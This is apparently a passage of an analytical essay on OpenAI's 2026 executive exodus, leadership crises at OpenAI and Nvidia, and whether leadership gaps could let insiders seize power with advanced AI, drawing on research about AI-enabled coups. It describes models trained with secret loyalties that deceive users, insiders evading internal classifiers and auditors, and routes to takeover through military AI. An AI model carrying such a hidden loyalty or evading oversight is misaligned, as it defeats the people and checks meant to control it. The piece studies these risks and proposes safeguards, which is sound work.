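Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive in 2026, but many of the people below him left. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites a count of thirteen senior departures by 21 August, and Chris Malone, the head of data centres, became the fourteenth. Fidji Simo, who had run the applications business, went on medical leave in the spring and stepped down in July. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August after eight months. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, said the same month that he was leaving too.

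Brockman, who had walked out with Altman in 2023, took over products when Simo went on leave and then nearly all commercial operations, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post based on reporting by The Verge. By August he was running the company day to day and answering only to Altman. Parekh sees this as a deliberate reorganisation before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Brockman has said that public attention makes every departure look more significant than it would elsewhere.

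Brockman's authority grew while responsibility for OpenAI's data centres spread across more people below him. Malone had reported to Brockman until a vice-president, Sachin Katti, took over Malone's group. Before Malone left, OpenAI had divided his work among three executives. It has also appointed a chief technology officer for computing capacity but has not publicly named that person.

These changes make Brockman the obvious successor if Altman left suddenly. He would have the necessary experience and authority, and Meng's work on African vice-presidents suggests that such power helps a deputy take office. But in 2023 Brockman resigned as soon as the board dismissed Altman. If he did so again, OpenAI would lose its chief executive and his most likely replacement on the same day, and the departures of 2026 have left fewer experienced executives to choose from. Nothing in the public record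 suggests that Brockman is a rival to Altman, so the crown prince problem is only theoretical for now.

### The two crises compared

| | OpenAI 2023 | Nvidia 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was a successor ready? | An interim one, who soon worked for Altman's return | An interim one, but no permanent candidate |
| Who accepted the decision? | Few employees; Microsoft offered Altman a job | Senior managers did in public; investors, some employees and the White House resisted |
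| How long did the uncertainty last? | From 17 to 21 November | From 12 to 23 November |
| Did anyone use the gap to take control? | No evidence of it, but the board changed | No evidence of it, but the president claimed influence over the choice |

Both companies could name a capable replacement within a day. On paper, Murati was better prepared than most interim leaders, because she already ran research, product and safety. Altman later wrote that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me", while Murati believed that OpenAI would have collapsed. Both could be true, because the team's skills were useful to the board only if the team was willing to stay. A successor must be able to do the job and willing to keep it from the previous leader. Murati was not willing to do that, and Kress appears to have been, but the board gave the job back to her predecessor without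 consulting her.

In both cases, the outcome depended on people other than those who accepted the new leader. OpenAI's directors lost because nearly all the staff could move to a single rival, Microsoft, which had the computers they needed. Nvidia's managers supported Kress, and the company had just reported excellent results, yet the board changed its mind within a week. Nvidia's employees probably had less power over their board than OpenAI's did, because a thousand engineers would find it harder to rebuild a chip company elsewhere than to keep training models at Microsoft. Shareholders and the government, which controls chip exports, had more power over Nvidia's board than its employees did.

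The crises were short partly because the former chief executives were available and wanted their jobs back. In Guinea, reinstatement could not settle the disputes that followed the deaths of Presidents Touré and Conté. Because both chief executives returned, neither company has shown how it would cope with losing its leader permanently.

Nobody is known to have used, or tried to use, either leadership gap to seize a company's technology. But some people and companies gained or lost influence. Microsoft gained an observer on OpenAI's board, and three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. At Nvidia, if Trump's account is right, he helped choose the head of a private-sector company that his administration regulates.

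## Would a leadership change help insiders seize power with AI?

In November 2023, OpenAI went five days without a settled chief executive. The dispute threatened the company, but it did not endanger the country because OpenAI's models could not have helped anyone overthrow a government. If later systems can, a leadership gap at an AI company or in a state could have much wider consequences.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. In April 2025 they judged existing systems too limited to help much.

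### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Anyone who seizes power today needs other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak plans and workers can strike. These checks would weaken if AI systems did the same jobs and obeyed one leader. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces, where autonomous weapons could replace soldiers. A head of state who is also the formal commander could openly ask for weapons that obey only the head of state, and a government that fears a foreign rival could rush them into service.

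AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do his company's research to build this loyalty into the next model. That model would pass it on to its successors, until one of them controlled military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but Davidson and colleagues describe the results as basic and easy to discover.

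A small group could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to build them, and each company may let fewer of its staff use the strongest versions. Human researchers need access to a model to improve it, but if AI took over that work, a few executives could keep the best models to themselves.

Davidson and colleagues define "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do. A president who used obedient AI to escape legal limits would be staging a self-coup. A chief executive who seized a government would not count under Powell and Thyne's definition, because he is not part of the state. The research on coup timing therefore applies most directly to generals and officials with access to AI, and least to people who run AI companies.

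Davidson and colleagues say little about timing and do not discuss succession, vacancies or how long a leader has served. The plotters in their fictional scenarios act for other reasons. In one, a man firmly in charge of a US government AI project sends combat robots to surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. In another, a president firmly in power hacks the military's AI systems after the legislature opposes him.

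Two of their remarks bear on leadership changes. They warn that political instability, like war or a pandemic, could lead governments to deploy AI with little oversight. They also expect that many potential plotters would seize power only if an easy chance came up. A leadership gap might provide one, but that is an inference from the research on states.

### Who had access to Astra?

Some exclusive access already exists. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. No earlier OpenAI model had that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that let it run commands on a computer when a web browser there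 opened a file.

OpenAI planned to release Astra but reserve its most advanced cyber functions for "a small group of alpha testers". A spokesperson said only a handful of partners would receive the full capabilities at first (Fortune, 2026). Wider access for defensive work would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

People OpenAI chose could use the model before then. On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. So for at least 25 days, OpenAI controlled who could use a model that might be this capable. Such delays are common. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June.

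This does not show that anyone could stage a coup with Astra, because breaking into a browser is very different from commanding an army. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hackers to seize power through them.

Restricting such a model may also be sensible. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving strong hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. But they would exclude executives and staff who do the final stages of training at AI companies, because they are well placed to insert a secret loyalty in a model. In its September announcement, OpenAI did not say who inside the company could use Astra without restrictions, or what would happen to their access if the chief executive left.

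### Why a leadership gap might be risky

Insiders who expect to lose their access have a reason to use it soon. Take an executive who is already willing to seize power. An attempt now would succeed with probability p₁, and an attempt in a year, with better AI, would succeed with probability p₂. If k is the chance that he will still have access in a year, he does better by acting now when:

k < p₁ ÷ p₂

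The threshold depends on how fast AI is improving, as these invented figures show:

| | Chance of success now | Chance of success in a year | He acts now if his chance of keeping access is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves quickly | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| AI improves slowly | 40% | 50% | 80% |

An executive with an even chance of dismissal would still wait if AI is improving quickly, but a one in four chance is enough to make him act if it is improving slowly. Someone who has already received notice has almost no chance of keeping access, so he would act now or not at all. He also has less to lose, because he is about to lose his post anyway. Mnangagwa was in a similar position after Mugabe dismissed him.

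A leadership change can also leave staff unsure whose orders are valid. In AXRP's August 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make everyone expect them to win, which is why they seize radio stations. Some also gather the top commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

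Something similar could happen in a company. An engineer who receives an unusual request to copy a model or widen someone's permissions can normally check whether the chief executive approved it. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days in 2023, so the answer might have depended on when the engineer asked. An executive who claimed to have the board's support could have been hard to refuse.

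It is also unclear whom an AI system should obey in such a dispute. Davidson and colleagues raise the case of a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal, and they don't claim to have an answer. Doing nothing can favour whoever has prepared, even if it may seem the safest default. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10 percent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to them if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

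The people who should notice tampering may also have left. Suppose five people independently review changes to a model, and each has a 40 percent chance of spotting a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. With two reviewers left, it drops to 64 percent. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman gave up their seats to settle the dispute. The journalists, investors and regulators drawn to a public crisis might discourage a plotter, but few of them can see who is changing permissions on a company's internal systems.

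The gap at OpenAI lasted only five days and the one at Nvidia 11, but AI could make such short gaps matter more. Davidson has estimated a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. At that speed, nine times the recent rate, an 11-day gap would bring as much progress as 99 days do now.

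### A company without a chief executive

A dismissed chief executive who kept control of the company's research systems for a few days could have a secret loyalty to himself built into the model then in training, and leave quietly. An officer who loses his post usually loses his troops too, but a hidden loyalty would outlast the executive's dismissal. He might wait years to use it, until later versions of the model ran important systems. Anyone comparing the dates of takeovers with the dates of leadership changes would then miss the connection.

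To use a leadership change to seize power, insiders would need AI that could alter a model without the human researchers noticing. Where people still do much of the work, a few days would probably be too short to make the change, and a colleague might report the attempt.

An interim chief executive can lawfully approve requests but may expect to lose that power within weeks. She could use the time to widen her own access or promote people who would protect that access. A permanent successor could undo this only if somebody had kept a record that the interim executive could not alter.

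### A government changing hands

In a government, whether a leadership change would help insiders seize power depends largely on whether AI systems obey an office or a person. If autonomous weapons obeyed the individual who was president when they entered service, he could still command them after losing an election. If they obeyed whoever held the office, command would pass to the winner at a fixed moment, as control of the American nuclear codes does. But an official would have to update the weapons to recognize the new president, and in a disputed election that official could decide who commanded them.

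Za'im and Hinnawi fell within months because officers who had helped them take power turned against them. A new president whose forces were machines that obeyed whoever held the office would have less to fear from a coup in his first months, because the machines would have no careers to protect and no rival patron. But he could also attempt a self-coup much earlier than a president who first had to win over his generals.

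The law may not prevent this. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots simply to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal in the United States. He thinks it would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, which makes no provision for a robot army.

An outgoing government may also have access to AI that it will lose on a known date. Davidson and colleagues expect heads of state and military leaders to be able to demand unrestricted use of the best systems on national security grounds. If they lost power in an election, they would have until the handover to use the AI to look for legal loopholes, plan a campaign against the result or break into rivals' communications. The more of this work AI did, the fewer officials they would have to trust with the plan.

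### Does capability matter more than timing?

Theories of coup timing are largely about human supporters, whom AI might replace. A new or sick ruler is vulnerable to a coup because his supporters doubt that he will keep rewarding them, but he would not need to reward AI. If a leader could seize power with AI alone, he would act when the AI became capable enough, however long he had been in office.

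During the shift from people to machines, however, human loyalty might become less secure. In the invented example from the Syrian case, an established ruler had an advantage of 36 over a challenger, and a new ruler had an advantage of only 8. Suppose supporters see a 70 percent chance that any ruler will soon replace them with AI. That leaves 30 percent of each advantage, or about 11 for the established ruler and 2 for the new one. The established ruler is then almost as exposed as a new ruler was before automation. Generals who expected to lose their jobs to machines would have a reason to attempt a coup before they were replaced.

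The loyalty mechanism might therefore matter most while automation is incomplete, and the critical moment might be the decision to automate the army rather than a change of leader. This fits Davidson and colleagues' emphasis on capability better than it fits the argument that a leadership gap is risky.

### Would a secure leader be more dangerous?

A chief executive who has run a company for ten years knows its systems, has chosen most of its senior staff and can explain away unusual requests. He can slowly build a secret loyalty into the company's AI and check that it works. A dismissed executive has to hurry while people are watching him. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that even before AI, gradual takeovers by heads of state looked more likely than military coups in mature democracies, and he expects AI to make them more likely still.

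A leader who is secure for now can still face a deadline. If self-coups become more likely towards the end of a term, as Zhu suggests, a powerful president in his last year may be both best placed to attempt one and about to lose access. This argument is weaker for companies, because a founder may have no fixed term and not expect to leave.

A secure leader is also more likely to be the long-term threat under the formula for acting now or waiting. He can wait until the AI is good enough, whereas an insider facing dismissal may have to act with a poor chance of success. Leadership changes could therefore lead to more attempts than secure tenure does, but fewer successful ones.

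### Can a company seize power without soldiers?

Company insiders do not command troops. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. He said this was because the weapons need soldiers to operate them, and those soldiers are committed to the law, and because several rival manufacturers would have to conspire. He called a corporate AI coup "more of a speculative idea" because it has so little precedent. The nearest examples are coups in poor countries that rich American companies helped to arrange, and those companies still needed local soldiers.

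AI could remove both obstacles if autonomous weapons replaced soldiers and only one to three companies supplied the AI behind them. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes by which a company insider might then gain an armed force:

- The insider hides a loyalty in the AI that the military uses.
- He hacks the military's autonomous weapons.
- He secretly builds new weapons in automated factories.

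The first two require the state to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, and the third requires AI that can design and manufacture weapons with almost no human help. The force might not have to be large, since only 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. But a small force succeeds only if others decide not to intervene, and soldiers might be more willing to resist a technology executive than one of their own generals.

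Staff can also resist by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The board gave way because the company could not run without them. If AI had done their work, the board could have ignored the threat. Automation would have helped the people with the legal right to decide there, but it would have given just as much help to a usurper who controlled the systems.

### What can we infer from no cases?

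Nobody has seized a state with advanced AI, so there is no rate of such events to compare across leaders or moments. The crises at OpenAI and Nvidia say almost nothing about the risk. Even if both had been fair tests, two gaps without a seizure would be compatible with a true risk of up to about 78 percent per gap, because two gaps would pass quietly about 5 percent of the time at that risk:

(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05

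The OpenAI and Nvidia cases were not fair tests, because OpenAI's models were too weak in 2023 to help insiders seize power and Nvidia mainly sells chips. The wide range reflects missing evidence and is no reason to think the risk is high.

Research on coups still gives good reason to expect that people act when they are about to lose a position they value, as in Zimbabwe, and that confusion over authority affects who obeys. Both findings apply whatever the weapon, including AI. But we cannot use the size of a leadership change's effect in a country with frequent coups to estimate its size at a software company in California. For now, the capability of AI and the number of people with access to it are better guides to the danger than the date of a leadership change.

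### Safeguards for a transition

Some safeguards would help only during a transition, while others would also restrain a leader whose authority nobody disputes. The second kind matters more if a secure leader is the most likely plotter.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Does it restrain the lawful leader? |
|---|---|---|
| A successor named in advance | Exploiting doubt about whose orders are valid | No |
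| Several people must approve sensitive access | Acting alone before losing access | Yes, unless he can replace them |
| No new access during a vacancy | Widening one's own permissions in the gap | No |
| Outside auditors | Tampering while internal oversight posts are empty | Yes, if he cannot shut them out |
| Shared access to frontier systems | Gaining a large advantage over everyone else | Yes |
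| AI that refuses to undermine oversight | Using AI where human staff would refuse | Yes, unless he can retrain it |

Davidson and colleagues do not discuss naming a successor in advance. In a company, having a named successor would let engineers know at once whose approval they need. It could also create a crown prince problem if the deputy already controlled the most powerful models. A company could reduce this risk by giving the deputy authority over ordinary business but no extra access to the models until the board confirmed the vacancy.

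Their nearest proposal, for a single AI project run by a government, is that the legislature might have to approve both appointments to top positions and removals from them. This would stop a president from replacing every official who objected to his plans. The approval process could also leave a post empty for longer, so the project would still need a deputy who could step in.

Davidson and colleagues want security for sensitive access that holds even against senior executives. They would divide the work so that one team writes the rules for a model's behaviour, another turns those rules into training data and a third trains the model. This would make it much harder for an insider in one team to give the model a secret loyalty, though two people could still conspire. They also suggest requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power. If the chief executive's post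 is vacant, any rule that requires the chief executive's signature could block legitimate work, including the shutdown of a dangerous system, so a company would have to name alternates or exempt emergency shutdowns.

Completely freezing access permissions during a vacancy, which they do not propose, would stop an interim leader from giving himself new powers but would also let a dismissed executive keep his old ones. The company could instead allow managers to withdraw access but not grant it. Somebody could abuse that rule to lock out rivals, much as the KGB cut off Gorbachev. Requiring two people from different departments to approve each withdrawal would make this harder.

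Outside auditors have the advantage of staying in place when a company's leadership changes. Davidson and colleagues want them to examine a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. An auditor who only asks the model questions could miss a loyalty the model had learned to hide. Even full access may not be enough if the company's AI is far better at hiding loyalties than the auditor's AI is at finding them.

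OpenAI already runs automated classifiers inside the company that examine its models' reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI designed its additional safety work on Astra to stop both malicious users and a model that acts without permission. A chief executive who could decide what counted as authorised might be able to avoid such checks.

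Sharing access to AI capabilities goes further, because it reduces what anyone could gain by controlling a company during a gap in leadership. Where the public cannot safely have a capability, such as expert strategic advice, Davidson and colleagues would give trusted outsiders the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. These outsiders would include directors, employees, auditors and legislators from several parties. They would share military capabilities much less widely, because each new user might leak or misuse them. OpenAI described its Daybreak Blue programme as a way to help defenders fix security flaws, not as a check on its own leaders.

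Companies could also train AI to refuse certain requests. Davidson and colleagues propose that a company's AI should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, this rule would favour the directors over the chief executive they had dismissed. It would be less useful if two groups each claimed to be the board. Their proposal that military AI should obey the law has the same problem, since rival presidents may both have legal arguments for their claims to office.

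Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections before acting. A new leader might also cancel them without bad intentions, because they slow research or because a predecessor introduced them. Internal company policies are the easiest to adopt and to drop. A law, or a contract that lets both the government and the company block dangerous projects, would remain in force when either side changed its leader.
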